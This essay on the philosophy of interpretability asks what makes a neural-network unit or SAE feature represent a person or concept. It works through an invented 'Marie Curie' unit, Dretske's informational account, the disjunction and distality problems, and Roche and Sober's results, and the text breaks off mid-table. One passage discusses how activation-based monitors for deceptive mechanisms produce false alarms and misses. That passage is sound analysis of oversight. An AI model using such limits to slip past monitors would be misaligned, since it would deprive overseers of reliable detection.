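# What makes a unit in a neural network represent a particular person or concept

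## Units, labels and what a label claims

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. These steps produce layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. Programmers don't choose what these numbers will stand for. The numbers depend on settings that the network acquires during training, and they look like long lists of decimals to a human reader. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the insides of such networks, try to work out what the numbers do. They often report their findings as labels, saying that one part of the model represents the Golden Gate Bridge, another coffee, and another a particular person. Whether such a label is correct is partly an engineering matter, but it also raises an old question in the philosophy of mind about what makes a brain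 state stand for one thing and not another.

### Neurons, directions, probes and features

"Unit" here means any item inside a network that carries a label. The simplest unit is a single neuron, which is one position in a layer's list of numbers and whose value changes with the input. Some neurons correspond to recognisable things, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look at patterns across neurons. The state of a layer with 4,000 neurons can be treated as a point *a* in a space of 4,000 dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed list of 4,000 weights, *d*, and the strength of the state along it is the sum *d*₁*a*₁ + *d*₂*a*₂ + … over all the neurons. A single neuron is the direction with one weight of 1 and the rest 0.

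Researchers can find a direction by training a probe, a small classifier. They collect inputs with and without some property, record the network's activations on each input, and fit the classifier to tell the two groups apart using those activations. If the classifier is linear, its weights define a direction.

Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without first choosing a property to look for. An SAE is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of directions from a learned dictionary, each multiplied by a strength. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the layer has neurons, and training pushes almost all the strengths to zero on any one input. Each entry is called a feature. The method rests on the superposition hypothesis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the idea that a network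 can represent more features than it has dimensions if each one is rarely active. The sum only approximates the original activations. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an SAE that had 16 million features, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's training computation.

The word "feature" has no settled meaning. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions, SAE dictionary entries and the nodes of larger circuits as things the word can refer to.

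### How a unit gets its label

Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on a language model and finds a feature that is active on a small share of text. She reads the twenty passages that activate it most strongly. They include a biography of Marie Curie, a page on the discovery of radium, a list of Nobel laureates and a school essay about Curie and her husband. She labels the feature "Marie Curie".

The simplest way to label a unit is to read the examples that activate it most strongly, but Sharkey and colleagues describe several ways this misleads. Readers tend to find the concepts they already have. The choice of text also affects the label. In one experiment on the language model BERT, annotators gave the same directions very different meanings depending on which collection the examples came from. Even arbitrarily chosen directions can have a plausible interpretation.

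To build a probe, a researcher first labels some passages as being about Marie Curie and others as not, then trains a classifier on the network's activations to distinguish the two groups. The classifier can work equally well by using any other difference between the groups, and a successful probe may pick up information that the network itself never uses.

Nobody can label millions of SAE features by hand, so a language model usually writes the descriptions. The pipeline in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is typical. It sorts documents into bins by how strongly they activate a feature, with a separate bin for documents that don't activate it. It takes a short snippet around the most active word in each sampled document, highlights the words with notable activation, and prompts a model to describe the feature in at most twenty words. The model then predicts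 from the description alone which bin each of 50 documents came from. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and true bins.

How informative a good score is depends on the inactive examples. If these are random passages about football and cooking, then "Marie Curie", "radioactivity" and "women scientists" would all score well for the invented unit. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore adds harder cases, in which the feature is inactive but a similar feature is active. McCann (2026) shows why such cases matter in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*. Among 722 SAE features labelled by human experts, McCann found only 235 different labels. About 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". The usual tests cannot detect this because they check whether a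 description fits a unit, not whether it fits that unit better than similar ones. McCann proposes a test that uses pairs of texts. One text activates the feature but not a similar feature, the other does the reverse, and a judge must tell from the description which is which. A description equally true of both features scores no better than chance.

Sharkey and colleagues recommend treating every label as a hypothesis and testing it on new inputs. But the verb "represents" doesn't specify what the hypothesis is, and we need to know that before we can test it.

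### Three senses of "represents"

In much of machine learning, a representation is any internal encoding of the input, so every layer of a network "represents" the sentence it is processing, whatever role its numbers play. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that the word is now used so liberally that it no longer picks out a useful kind of thing. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, find the engineering use helpful and object only when people draw larger conclusions from it, such as inferring from similar internal structure in different models that the models are converging on the structure of reality.

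A stronger sense requires a unit to carry information about some named thing, as smoke carries information about fire. The usual measure is mutual information. For two variables *X* and *Y* it is

*I*(*X*, *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*),

where *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about *X* and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once *Y* is known. Suppose that the Marie Curie unit is active on 20 passages out of 1,000, that 20 passages mention her, and that 18 passages fall in both groups. The unit then carries about 0.11 bits of information about whether a passage mentions her, out of a possible 0.14. Suppose also that 40 of the passages mention radioactivity and that the unit is active on 15 of those. It then carries about 0.06 bits about radioactivity as well. In this sense it represents both, one better than the other. The two passages on which it was active without any mention of her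 lower the score, but nothing marks them as mistakes.

In the third sense, a unit has content that can be right or wrong. If the unit's content is Marie Curie and it becomes active on a passage about somebody else, the network has misrepresented the passage. Representation in this sense requires more than carrying information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that, on the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so, which means that information cannot be false.

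In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compared how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the term "representation" and sorted the uses into three levels. At Level 1, any state that carries information is a representation, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. This level covers both weaker senses above. Level 2 requires that the information be relevant to the system's goals or be in a format that later stages could read. Researchers often test for such a format with a linear probe. Level 3 requires that the system actually use the state. To show this, researchers generally have to alter the state and observe what changes.

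Misrepresentation first becomes possible at Level 2. A person wearing glasses that flip the image will reach to the wrong side of a cup, yet their visual system carries as much information about the cup as before. We can call that state a misrepresentation only if we assume a task, such as grasping the cup. Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, since each suits different research. In their informal poll at a neuroscience conference in 2024, some visitors said they thought about representation at a more demanding level than the one at which they published, and nobody reported the opposite. The sample was small, but the result fits the worry that researchers often use evidence for a less demanding level to support claims about a more demanding one.

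Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, offers three criteria for the third sense: the activations carry information about a property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding includes the last criterion because researchers use misrepresentation to explain a model's errors. For example, if a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, a researcher may suggest that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb, which makes sense only if an internal state can misrepresent a word. Yetman also requires information and use, so both accounts require more than a correlation. But Yetman adds that the information and its use must support robust behaviour, whether or not that behaviour succeeds. Someone who consistently holds a map the wrong way round still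 has a map, even though they will fail to reach their destination.

*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) argues that the evidence does not warrant a general belief that single units or layers stand for individual aspects of the world. Some units may still do so, but each label needs its own evidence.

### Vehicle and content

Philosophers separate the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that does the representing, from its content, what that state represents. In the invented case, the vehicle is an entry in an SAE's dictionary, which sits at a certain layer and affects certain later computations. The content, if the label is right, is a physicist born in Warsaw. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, observe that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both, which conflates two lines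 of research. One is about which contents models learn to represent, for example whether a language model represents people and places or only patterns of words. The other is about what the vehicles are like. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) takes up the philosopher Nicholas Shea's suggestion that vehicles could be something like sets of points in activation space, rather than neurons or directions.

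The question between these is what makes a state represent cats, and not dogs or cat-shaped things. Williams and colleagues call this the search for a theory of content. The candidates they mention are the state's relations to inputs, to the system's behaviour, to training examples and to other internal states. Researchers can measure all of these relations for a given state and still disagree about its content, because they disagree about which relations determine it.

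### Five rivals for "Marie Curie"

The researcher's twenty passages fit other labels nearly as well. Most texts about Marie Curie mention her husband Pierre, discuss radioactivity, and contain the string "Curie". All of them are about a woman scientist and about the first person to win two Nobel Prizes. To tell these labels apart, the researcher needs passages that have some of these features without the others, such as one about radioactivity that doesn't mention Curie.

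| Label | The unit should be active on | The unit should be inactive on |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie | Maria Skłodowska's childhood in Warsaw | the Curie temperature of iron |
| Pierre Curie (a confusable individual) | Pierre's work on crystals with his brother Jacques | Marie's wartime X-ray vans, years after his death |
| Radioactivity (an associated topic) | Henri Becquerel's experiments with uranium salts | Maria Skłodowska's childhood in Warsaw |
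| The string "Curie" (a text pattern) | the Curie temperature of iron | any passage that calls her only Maria Skłodowska |
| First person to win two Nobel Prizes (an equivalent description) | a quiz question that describes the winner without a name | a novel in which Marie Curie never wins a second prize |
| Women scientists (a broader class) | Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images of DNA | Henri Becquerel's experiments with uranium salts |

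These predictions assume that the unit works well. A unit that represents Marie Curie could still activate by mistake on a passage about Pierre, so this result could mean either that the label is wrong or that the activation is an error. Philosophers call the problem of deciding between these explanations the disjunction problem. A further difficulty, the distality problem, is that the string "Curie" is a more direct cause of the activation than the woman it names, so the unit might represent the string instead.

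Real units show the same ambiguity. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined SAE features in Llama 3.1, an openly available language model. One feature, which an automatic system had labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese. This is good evidence that it responds to the topic rather than to a string of letters. Another feature, from a later layer, was labelled "references to coffee" but was active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". Two units with almost the same label can therefore differ in the same way that "Marie Curie" differs from "Curie". The study works through selected examples, so it doesn't measure how often such labels fail.

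The difference matters when somebody acts on the label. Ronge and colleagues suppressed the second coffee feature and had the model continue a sentence about a funeral. The unaltered model's continuation mentioned a "coffin", while the altered model's used terms such as "casket" instead. An engineer who suppressed the feature to stop the model from discussing coffee would have changed how it writes about burials. Suppressing the invented unit to remove a model's output about Marie Curie carries the same risk. If the unit responds to the string, the edit could disturb answers about magnetism and miss passages that use her maiden name. If it responds to women scientists, the edit could damage answers about Rosalind Franklin.

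A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the unit is active would make the same errors, in the form of false alarms and misses, though a loose label may do less harm here. Sharkey and colleagues note that it may be hard to tell units that merely recognise deceptive behaviour from mechanisms that cause it, and that a method which flags both can still help to catch those mechanisms. This works as long as somebody examines the alarms, but less well when the monitor shuts the system down on its own or when people take the absence of an alarm to mean that nothing is wrong.

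## Why correlation does not settle what a unit represents

The evidence for labeling a unit "Marie Curie" usually starts with a correlation. The unit is active on passages about her and inactive on most others. Some philosophers have hoped to explain what mental states are about in a similar way. Dennis Stampe set out an early causal theory in 1977, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. These theories begin with the idea that a brain state is about dogs because dogs cause it. But foxes in poor light and images of dogs on the retina can also cause that state, so a causal theory has to explain why the state is about dogs and not its other causes.

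### Dretske's informational account

*Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1981) replaced the notion of a cause with a condition on probabilities. *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) defines a signal *r* as carrying the information that *s* is *F* if the probability that *s* is *F* is 1 given *r*, and less than 1 without it. Both probabilities take into account what the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading makes this certain. The connection must also be more than a coincidence. If two rooms happen to be at the same temperature, the thermometer in one still carries no information about the other.

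Dretske wanted to know which information a single signal carries. Mutual information doesn't determine this because it is an average over all inputs.

Dretske had three reasons for setting the probability at 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could make *F* and *G* each 0.91 probable while leaving "*F* and *G*" below 0.9, so it would carry each piece of information but not the two together. Information could also get lost in copying. If C makes B 0.91 probable and B makes A 0.91 probable, C may make A less than 0.9 probable, even though neither step lost anything. Finally, any lower threshold would be arbitrary. If someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, we don't know before looking that it is red, so he saw no reason to say that we have the information that it is.

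Critics thought Dretske's requirement of certainty was too strict. Suppes objected to it in *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, and Scarantino argues in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* that most signals in perception and behaviour would carry no information by this standard. A ringing doorbell doesn't make it certain that there is a visitor, because children sometimes ring and run away. Dretske replied that we may treat some conditions, such as sound wiring, as fixed. Scarantino answers that the absence of mischievous children is not a condition of that kind.

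A more important difficulty for labels is that a unit's activity can correlate with a person without carrying the information that a passage is about that person. Suppose the researcher tests the invented Marie Curie unit on 10,000 new passages, of which 100 are about Marie and 50 are about Pierre only. The unit is active on 90 of the passages about Marie, 30 of those about Pierre, and no others. When it is active, the probability that the passage is about Marie is 90/120, or 0.75. Because this is less than 1, the unit doesn't carry the information that the passage is about her, by Dretske's definition. If the pattern is reliable, the unit does carry the information that the passage is about Marie or Pierre.

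Dretske accepted that a signal carrying the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a circle or a square. He also accepted that if the boy at the door could be either of two twins, seeing him doesn't carry the information that he is Jimmy. This is plausible as an account of what we can learn from a signal. But as an account of content, it oddly implies that a state can never be wrong, because the state's content is whatever its occurrence guarantees.

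### The disjunction problem

Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, gives a general argument against the view that a state represents whatever it correlates with best. Suppose that situations of type S usually cause a state R, but situations of type T occasionally cause it instead. A theorist wants to say that R represents S, and that the occurrences caused by T are mistakes. But every occurrence of R goes with S or T, while only some go with S, so R correlates best with "S or T". On the correlation view, R therefore represents "S or T", and the supposed mistakes are correct. The same argument applies to any further cause of R.

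Fodor thought that some causal theory was the best hope for explaining content, and he later offered his own, which relies on the way some causal connections depend on others. Dretske's answer relied on what happens while a creature is learning.

Leaving Pierre out of the test passages wouldn't solve the problem. The unit's 90 activations would then all be on passages about Marie, but the unit would still respond to a passage about Pierre if it were given one. Fodor pointed out that, on Dretske's account, a state's content depends partly on what would have caused it, even if those causes never occur.

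By "correlation" Fodor meant the conditional probability that machine-learning researchers call precision, the share of a unit's activations that fall on passages of a given kind. Precision is 0.75 for "Marie" and 1 for "Marie or Pierre." Fodor's argument works because adding alternatives to a label can never lower its precision.

Recall is the reverse probability, the share of passages of a given kind on which the unit is active. It is 90/100, or 0.9, for "Marie" but only 120/150, or 0.8, for "Marie or Pierre", because the unit is inactive on many of the passages about Pierre. The recall of a disjunction of two separate classes is a weighted average of their individual recalls, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. "Marie" is therefore the better label by recall. Researchers often combine precision *P* and recall *R* in the F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is 0.82 for "Marie" and 0.89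 for the disjunction, so which label is better depends on the score used.

Under Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory (1999), which uses recall, a mental term refers to the natural kind whose members are most effective at causing it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one kind sets off a term on four out of six encounters and another on three out of three. The term refers to the second kind, although the first set it off more times. Rupert restricts the theory to natural kinds partly to exclude classes such as "dog, or fox on a dark night". The encyclopedia's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* observe that he may not need the restriction for this, because recall already excludes the disjunction if dogs are more effective than foxes at causing the term. The restriction also means that the theory doesn't cover a unit for Marie Curie, who is an individual and not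 a kind.

Without the restriction, choosing a label by recall can produce one that is too narrow. Suppose the unit is active on all 40 passages that discuss Marie Curie's work on radium. The label "Marie Curie at work on radium" then has a recall of 1 and scores higher than "Marie Curie", even though the unit is also active on 50 passages about other parts of her life.

Usher (2001), in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, proposed that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, as measured by mutual information. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, explain that his theory requires the represented thing to make the state more probable than any other thing does, and the state to make that thing more probable than any other state does. Eliasmith (2005), in *A New Perspective on Representational Problems*,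 similarly distinguishes the perspective of an observer, who starts with the stimulus and studies how the neurons respond, from that of an animal, which must work out what is in the world from the neural response. Eliasmith thinks neuroscientists have relied too heavily on the observer's perspective.

These theories allow for some error, since a state can represent dogs even if a fox occasionally causes it. Artiga and Sebastián object that the theories allow too little. A harmless insect called the dronefly has evolved to look like a honeybee, and predators avoid both. Suppose a predator's brain state occurs on 60% of encounters with either insect, and droneflies are more common than bees. Droneflies then cause most occurrences of the state. If bees evolve to look slightly less like typical bees, a dronefly will even be more likely than a bee to cause the state when the predator encounters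 it. Yet the state explains the predator's behaviour only if it means something like "bee" or "dangerous insect", because a predator that recognised a dronefly would eat it.

They also object that statistical theories make content depend on how common things are, so that killing bees could change the content of a frog's mental state. A researcher can similarly change a label's precision by changing the collection of passages. If the collection had 500 passages about Pierre alone instead of 50, and the unit responded to them at the same rate, its precision for Marie would fall from 0.75 to 0.23, even though nothing inside the network had changed.

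### Four kinds of unwanted cause

Pierre is a lookalike, the first of four kinds of unwanted cause that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists. Foxes and stuffed dogs are also lookalikes, and they can trigger the state that represents dogs.

Direct stimulation, such as by LSD or an electrode in the brain, might also set off the state when there is no animal nearby. Rupert's theory largely avoids this problem in people, since it counts only causes a person has encountered, and few people have electrodes in their brains. The problem is more common in neural networks because researchers routinely set activations by hand. This activates the unit every time, so the unit's recall for the intervention is 1, but nobody would say that the unit represents the intervention.

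Questions can also bring a thing to mind. Somebody who hears "What kind of animal is named Fido?" may think of a dog, and a quiz question about the discovery of polonium may activate the Marie Curie unit. The *Notes* point out that these cases involve no mistake, so the disjunction problem is wider than the problem of explaining error. We still need a reason why the state is about dogs and not about questions. A small child may think of pigs more reliably on hearing "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" than on seeing a pig. If a concept referred to whatever activates it most reliably, the child's concept of a pig would refer to the question.

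The remaining kind consists of steps on the causal path. A dog affects the brain only through light, the retina and the optic nerve, and the brain state correlates with each of these as well as with the dog.

### The distality problem

The problem of choosing among these steps is called the distality problem, and it also arises in Dretske's account. In one of his examples, the sound that reaches someone's ears carries the information that the doorbell is ringing and that somebody is pressing the button. Both meet his definition, so the definition gives no reason to prefer either as the content.

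A language model's only input about Marie Curie is text. Suppose some text pattern, perhaps the string "Curie" close to a word about research, is present in exactly the 120 passages on which the unit is active. The pattern's precision and recall are both 1, so its F1 score is also 1. Recall was a reason to prefer "Marie" to "Marie or Pierre", but it is now a stronger reason to prefer the text pattern to both.

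Some such pattern always exists, because the unit's activation depends entirely on the text the network receives. The pattern may be a long, untidy list of alternatives. The coffee feature that Ronge and colleagues found active in three languages can't depend on a single string of letters, but it could depend on a list with an entry for each language. The activations of the previous layer are even closer to the unit. They determine its value exactly, so they correlate with it better than anything in the outside world does.

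Artiga and Sebastián make the same point about brains. Neuroscientists usually say the fusiform face area, a region of the visual system, represents faces. Suppose some of its cells respond selectively to faces, and a face is the most likely thing to be present when they do. The signal from the face reaches these cells through neurons in the thalamus, an earlier stage of processing. The cells' activity will normally depend even more closely on those neurons than on faces. A theory based on the strongest statistical dependence would therefore imply that the face area represents activity in the thalamus.

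Rupert could reply that patterns of light and thalamic activity are not natural kinds. Artiga and Sebastián answer that if they are natural kinds, the problem remains, and if they are not, Rupert's theory implies that nobody can represent them, though people sometimes do. Eliasmith proposes a different condition: a state cannot represent anything connected to it by a computation inside the system. This would exclude the thalamus but not light or face-like objects. It would also exclude too much, since some brain states seem to represent other states of the brain or body.

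### Roche and Sober's result

These failures might be due to the particular scores people have tried. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober investigated whether any theory could do better using only a list of a state's possible causes and the probabilities that connect the state to them. They call these purely probabilistic causal theories, and the probabilities they use are objective rather than degrees of belief.

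Let B mean that the state occurs, which here means that the unit is active. In the disjunction problem, the candidate contents are X, Y, and "X or Y". X and Y are never true together, sometimes neither is true, and B sometimes occurs with X and sometimes with Y. A theory can handle the problem if it gives the content as X alone for at least one set of probabilities that meets these conditions.

For the distality problem, Roche and Sober consider a causal chain in which a remote cause D produces X, X produces a nearer cause C, and C produces B. Each step makes all the later ones more probable. Each also "screens off" the steps before it. For example, once we know whether C has happened, learning about X or D doesn't change the probability of B. A theory can handle the problem if, for at least one set of probabilities that meets these conditions, it assigns B the content X rather than C or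 D.

Roche and Sober call the task of handling both problems the hard problem. The two sets of probabilities may differ, and neither has to be realistic. They therefore think that failing at this task rules a theory out, but that succeeding counts only slightly in its favour.

They tested eight theories, T1 to T8. Pr(X given B) corresponds to precision, and Pr(B given X) to recall.

| Theory | The content is X if and only if | Disjunction problem | Distality problem |
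|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Pr(X given B) is 1 | fails | fails |
| T2 | Pr(B given X) is 1 | passes | fails |
| T3 | B raises the probability of X | passes | fails |
| T4 | X raises the probability of B (equivalent to T3) | passes | fails |
| T5 | Pr(X given B) is higher than for any rival to X | fails | passes |
| T6 | Pr(B given X) is higher than for any rival to X | passes | fails |
| T7 | B raises the probability of X by more than that of any rival | passes | fails |
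| T8 | X raises the probability of B by more than any rival does | passes | fails |

T1 is close to Dretske's definition, T6 to Rupert's theory, and T7 and T8 to those of Usher and Eliasmith.

T1 and T5 do not solve the disjunction problem, for the reason Fodor gave. B sometimes occurs with Y instead of X, so the probability of X given B is less than 1 and less than the probability of "X or Y" given B.

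The failure of recall (T6) on the distality problem follows from one equation. Since X affects B only through C,

Pr(B given X) = Pr(C given X) × Pr(B given C) + Pr(not C given X) × Pr(B given not C).

This is a weighted average of two numbers, the larger of which is Pr(B given C). The average must be lower than that, so C always has higher recall than X. In the invented case, the text pattern appears in 90 of the 100 passages about Marie, and the unit is active whenever the pattern is present and never otherwise. The recall for Marie is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The argument that a disjunction can't have higher recall than its better half also shows that a person can't have higher recall than the text through which she appears in the network's input.

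T2 and T8 fail for the same reason. T3 and T4 fail because every link in the chain meets their condition, so they can't single out X. T7 fails because B always raises the probability of C more than it raises the probability of X.

Only T5, the precision theory, avoids the distality problem. In Roche and Sober's example, the probability given B is about 0.68 for X, 0.64 for D and 0.63 for C. X can be more probable than C because B often occurs without C. A reviewer of their paper suggested a more natural case, in which X causes different retinal images on different occasions, so no single image accompanies B as often as X does. Similarly, if half of the unit's activations came from one text pattern and half from another, each pattern's precision would be 0.5, below the 0.75 for Marie. But the precision of "one pattern or the other" would be 1, and Roche and Sober make the same point about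 the images in reply to the reviewer.

Combining precision with recall does not solve the hard problem, and neither does joining the conditions of any other group of theories with "and" or "or". Counting T3 and T4 as one, there are seven distinct theories, which form 120 groups of two or more and therefore 240 hybrids. A hybrid that uses "and" excludes the right answer, X, when X fails any one condition, while a hybrid that uses "or" lets in a wrong answer when a rival meets any one condition. For example, "highest precision and highest recall" fails on disjunction because of the precision condition and on distality because of the recall condition.

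### Correlation coefficients, mutual information and a stranger measure

Roche and Sober considered three ways to escape this result. One is to weaken each theory so that it gives only a sufficient condition for content or only a necessary one. Theories that give only sufficient conditions can't exclude any candidate, so they solve neither problem. Those that give only necessary conditions fail in the same pattern shown in the table.

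Another is to use a better measure of association. Fodor's "correlation" was a conditional probability, whereas statisticians generally mean the correlation coefficient, which for two propositions is

*r*(X, B) = [Pr(X and B) − Pr(X)Pr(B)] / √[Pr(X)Pr(not X)Pr(B)Pr(not B)].

A disjunction doesn't always have a higher correlation coefficient than its parts, so a theory based on *r* can handle the disjunction problem for some probabilities, but it can't handle the distality problem for any. The theory fails on both problems for the invented unit, because *r* is 0.82 for Marie, 0.89 for "Marie or Pierre" and 1 for the text pattern.

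Mutual information applies to a way of dividing up the possibilities, not to a single proposition, so Roche and Sober suggest a theory with two steps. We first find the division that shares the most information with B, and then choose the member of that division whose probability B raises by the largest factor. With the invented counts, the division into "Marie", "Pierre only" and "neither" shares 0.084 bits with the unit's activity, while the division into "Marie or Pierre" and "neither" shares 0.083. We therefore choose the finer division in the first step and Marie in the second.

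However, the division into passages with and without the text pattern shares 0.094 bits with the unit's activity, which is all the uncertainty there is about that activity. The division into "Marie" and "not Marie" shares only 0.060. This is an instance of the data processing inequality, a theorem about chains in which each step depends only on the one before. An earlier step in such a chain can't share more information with the end than a later step does, so a distal cause can share at most as much as a nearer one.

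Roche and Sober think the remaining escape has some promise. T7 measures how much B raises the probability of X by simple subtraction, Pr(X given B) − Pr(X). Their new theory, T11, squares both terms first:

Pr(X given B)² − Pr(X)².

T11 passes both tests. In the distality example, it gives X a score of 0.393, compared with 0.377 for the nearer cause and 0.277 for the more remote one.

Roche and Sober don't believe T11 is the right theory of content. They call its measure strange and see no reason to square the probabilities rather than cube them. Their proof against T7 covers every measure that meets a modest condition: if B is more likely when hypothesis 1 is true than when hypothesis 2 is true, and less likely when hypothesis 1 is false than when hypothesis 2 is false, then B supports hypothesis 1 more. T11 avoids this proof only because its measure violates the condition, which most people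 would want a measure of support to meet.

T11 also fails a slightly stricter version of the disjunction problem, in which X and Y both make B more probable, as lookalikes normally do. In the example that T11 passes, Y makes B much less probable, as if passages about Pierre suppressed the unit. For the invented unit, a passage about Pierre raises the probability of activity from 0.012 to 0.6, and T11 gives "Marie" 0.56 and "Marie or Pierre" almost exactly 1. T3, T4 and T7 also fail in such cases, because B raises the probability of the disjunction by the sum of the amounts for X and Y. So T11 shows that no proof can cover every purely probabilistic theory, but it doesn't give researchers a usable way to choose a label.

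### Theories that use more than probabilities

The result doesn't apply to theories that use facts other than probabilities. Two units could have identical probabilities and still differ in how later parts of the system use them, or in why training produced them. Eliasmith (2005) combines statistical dependence with the "decoders" that determine how later stages transform a neural signal, so the theory doesn't rely on probabilities alone. Rupert's restriction to natural kinds also goes beyond probabilities, though the objections to it still stand.

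Artiga and Sebastián suggest adding the notion of function. A state may correlate best with something nearby and still have the function of representing something further away. They note that this is awkward for informational theories, because if function selects the more distant cause despite the stronger correlation with the nearer one, it's unclear what the correlation contributes. In *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, Usher resists the appeal to function, arguing that such theories have their own difficulties and that an account based on statistical relations and on how well a creature sorts things into categories is closer to neuroscientific practice. But Roche and Sober show that Usher's two conditions from 2001, taken alone, can't solve the distality problem, since the nearer cause always makes the state more probable than the more distant one does.

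This limits what a larger or better test set can achieve in interpretability. Passages that distinguish Marie Curie from her husband, or from the string "Curie", can rule out particular labels for the unit. But each new test set only supplies a new set of probabilities, and some property of the text or state of an earlier layer will always match the unit's activity at least as well as Marie Curie does.

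## How a unit can be wrong

A unit misrepresents when it is active on a passage that isn't about what the unit represents, as when a unit for Marie Curie is active on a passage about Pierre Curie. This is an error only if the unit's activity normally carries information about who is being described, so a unit that carries no such information doesn't misrepresent anyone.

### Why a theory of content must allow for error

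On the simplest causal theory, a unit represents whatever activates it, so the unit is right about both Marie and Pierre. Researchers who accepted this couldn't explain a wrong answer about Pierre by saying that the model had misrepresented him as Marie. They also couldn't call one detector more accurate than another. A unit that was active on every passage about a scientist would be a perfect detector of scientists, and retraining it to respond only to Marie would change what it represents without making it more accurate.

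In the dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* (2025), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth and philosopher Steve Petersen argue that most interpretability work doesn't deal with this problem. Petersen imagines a brain state that correlates closely with pictures of the actress Halle Berry but also occurs when the person sees a picture of a Halle Berry impersonator. We want to say that the state is mistaken about the impersonator. Under a theory based on information, however, the state's content is "Halle Berry or a Halle Berry impersonator", so the state is correct. Similarly, someone who looks out of a window at night and takes a cow for a horse would correctly perceive a "horse, or cow at night".

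Wentworth applies the second example to a model that turns noisy images into clean ones. If the model is given a noisy image of a cow at night, its horse direction might become active, and it might then produce a horse. A researcher looking for a direction that is active only on horses would reject this one or call it polysemantic, even though the model uses it for horses. Activations that don't fit a label can therefore come from the model's mistakes, even when the label is right.

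Petersen finds language models harder to judge. We say an image classifier is wrong when it labels a raccoon as a cat, but only because we want it to pick out cats. When a language model states that Santa Claus exists, it may be predicting text well and be wrong only by its readers' standards. Petersen wants to explain how a state can be wrong by its own standard, and he looks for that standard in the state's function. A state could have a function it fails to perform, just as a stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood. Wentworth thinks this at least addresses the problem, but he isn't convinced it is the right solution.

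A commenter on the dialogue objects that past selection may not provide the standard for error. If none of a person's ancestors saw a cow at night, evolution never selected against treating one as a horse. The commenter suggests looking at future selection instead. On this view, the response was a malfunction if it disappears after a friend points out the cow's horns.

Another commenter would define error without using function. On this view, if a horse neuron fires when an observer sees a cow at night, the activity is a mistake if and only if it leads the observer to make bad predictions, for example about what a torch would reveal. If the observer gives equal odds to brown fur and black-and-white patches, the state means "horse or cow at night" and is correct, but if they confidently expect a horse, it is wrong. This standard suits language models because their outputs are predictions,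 but a model can predict text accurately when the text is false. For example, if a website wrongly says that Pierre Curie was born in Warsaw, a model that continues the page with "Warsaw" has predicted well.

Another suggestion was that researchers consider too few labels. If the list includes "looks like a horse", the state is correct about the cow, which does look like a horse in the dark. But the state then represents a nearer cause, the horse-like appearance, and the observer still makes an error in concluding that there is a horse outside. A more useful point from the comments is that a state can be partly right. The observer has correctly located an animal that other people would also take for a horse. Similarly, the Curie unit's activity on a passage about Pierre might lead the model to treat him correctly as a physicist and Nobel laureate, and be wrong only about which one he is.

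### Four explanations of one activation

The unit is active on a passage that says Curie and a brother, Jacques, discovered in 1880 that quartz crystals produce an electric charge under pressure. Only Pierre fits this description, but the passage contains neither his first name nor a pronoun.

The model may have misidentified Pierre as Marie. In that case, the unit represents Marie, and its activation is a misrepresentation. Harding notes that this can happen because the layers that produce the activation malfunction, or because they work normally but the inputs have changed. Some philosophers count it as misrepresentation only when the layers malfunction.

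Alternatively, the unit's content may be "Marie or Pierre", in which case the activation is correct. Training doesn't require each unit to match one of our words. One commenter observes that a network could recognise objects perfectly using components for classes as odd as "horse, cow at night, submarine or tarantula's back leg", if it had enough of them in a suitable arrangement.

The network might also use separate directions for Marie and Pierre while the SAE, the measuring tool, has a single feature that overlaps with both. Another commenter calls this mismeasurement and gives the example of an SAE feature for cats that is also active on raccoons. The network's own cat detector may respond to raccoons, or the response may be a by-product of how the SAE learned its features, in which case the mistake is the researcher's rather than the network's.

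Finally, the passage may bring Marie to mind without being about her, as a quiz question about polonium might. Texts about Pierre often go on to mention his wife, so a unit that made her name more probable would help the model predict them. Its activity would mean only that she is relevant to the passage, which would be correct.

The explanations imply different results, so a researcher can test them. She can ask the model where the Curie in the passage was born, since Pierre was born in Paris and Marie in Warsaw. She can also suppress the unit, change the passage or use a different measuring tool.

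| Explanation | The model's likely answer | Likely effect of suppressing the unit | Further evidence |
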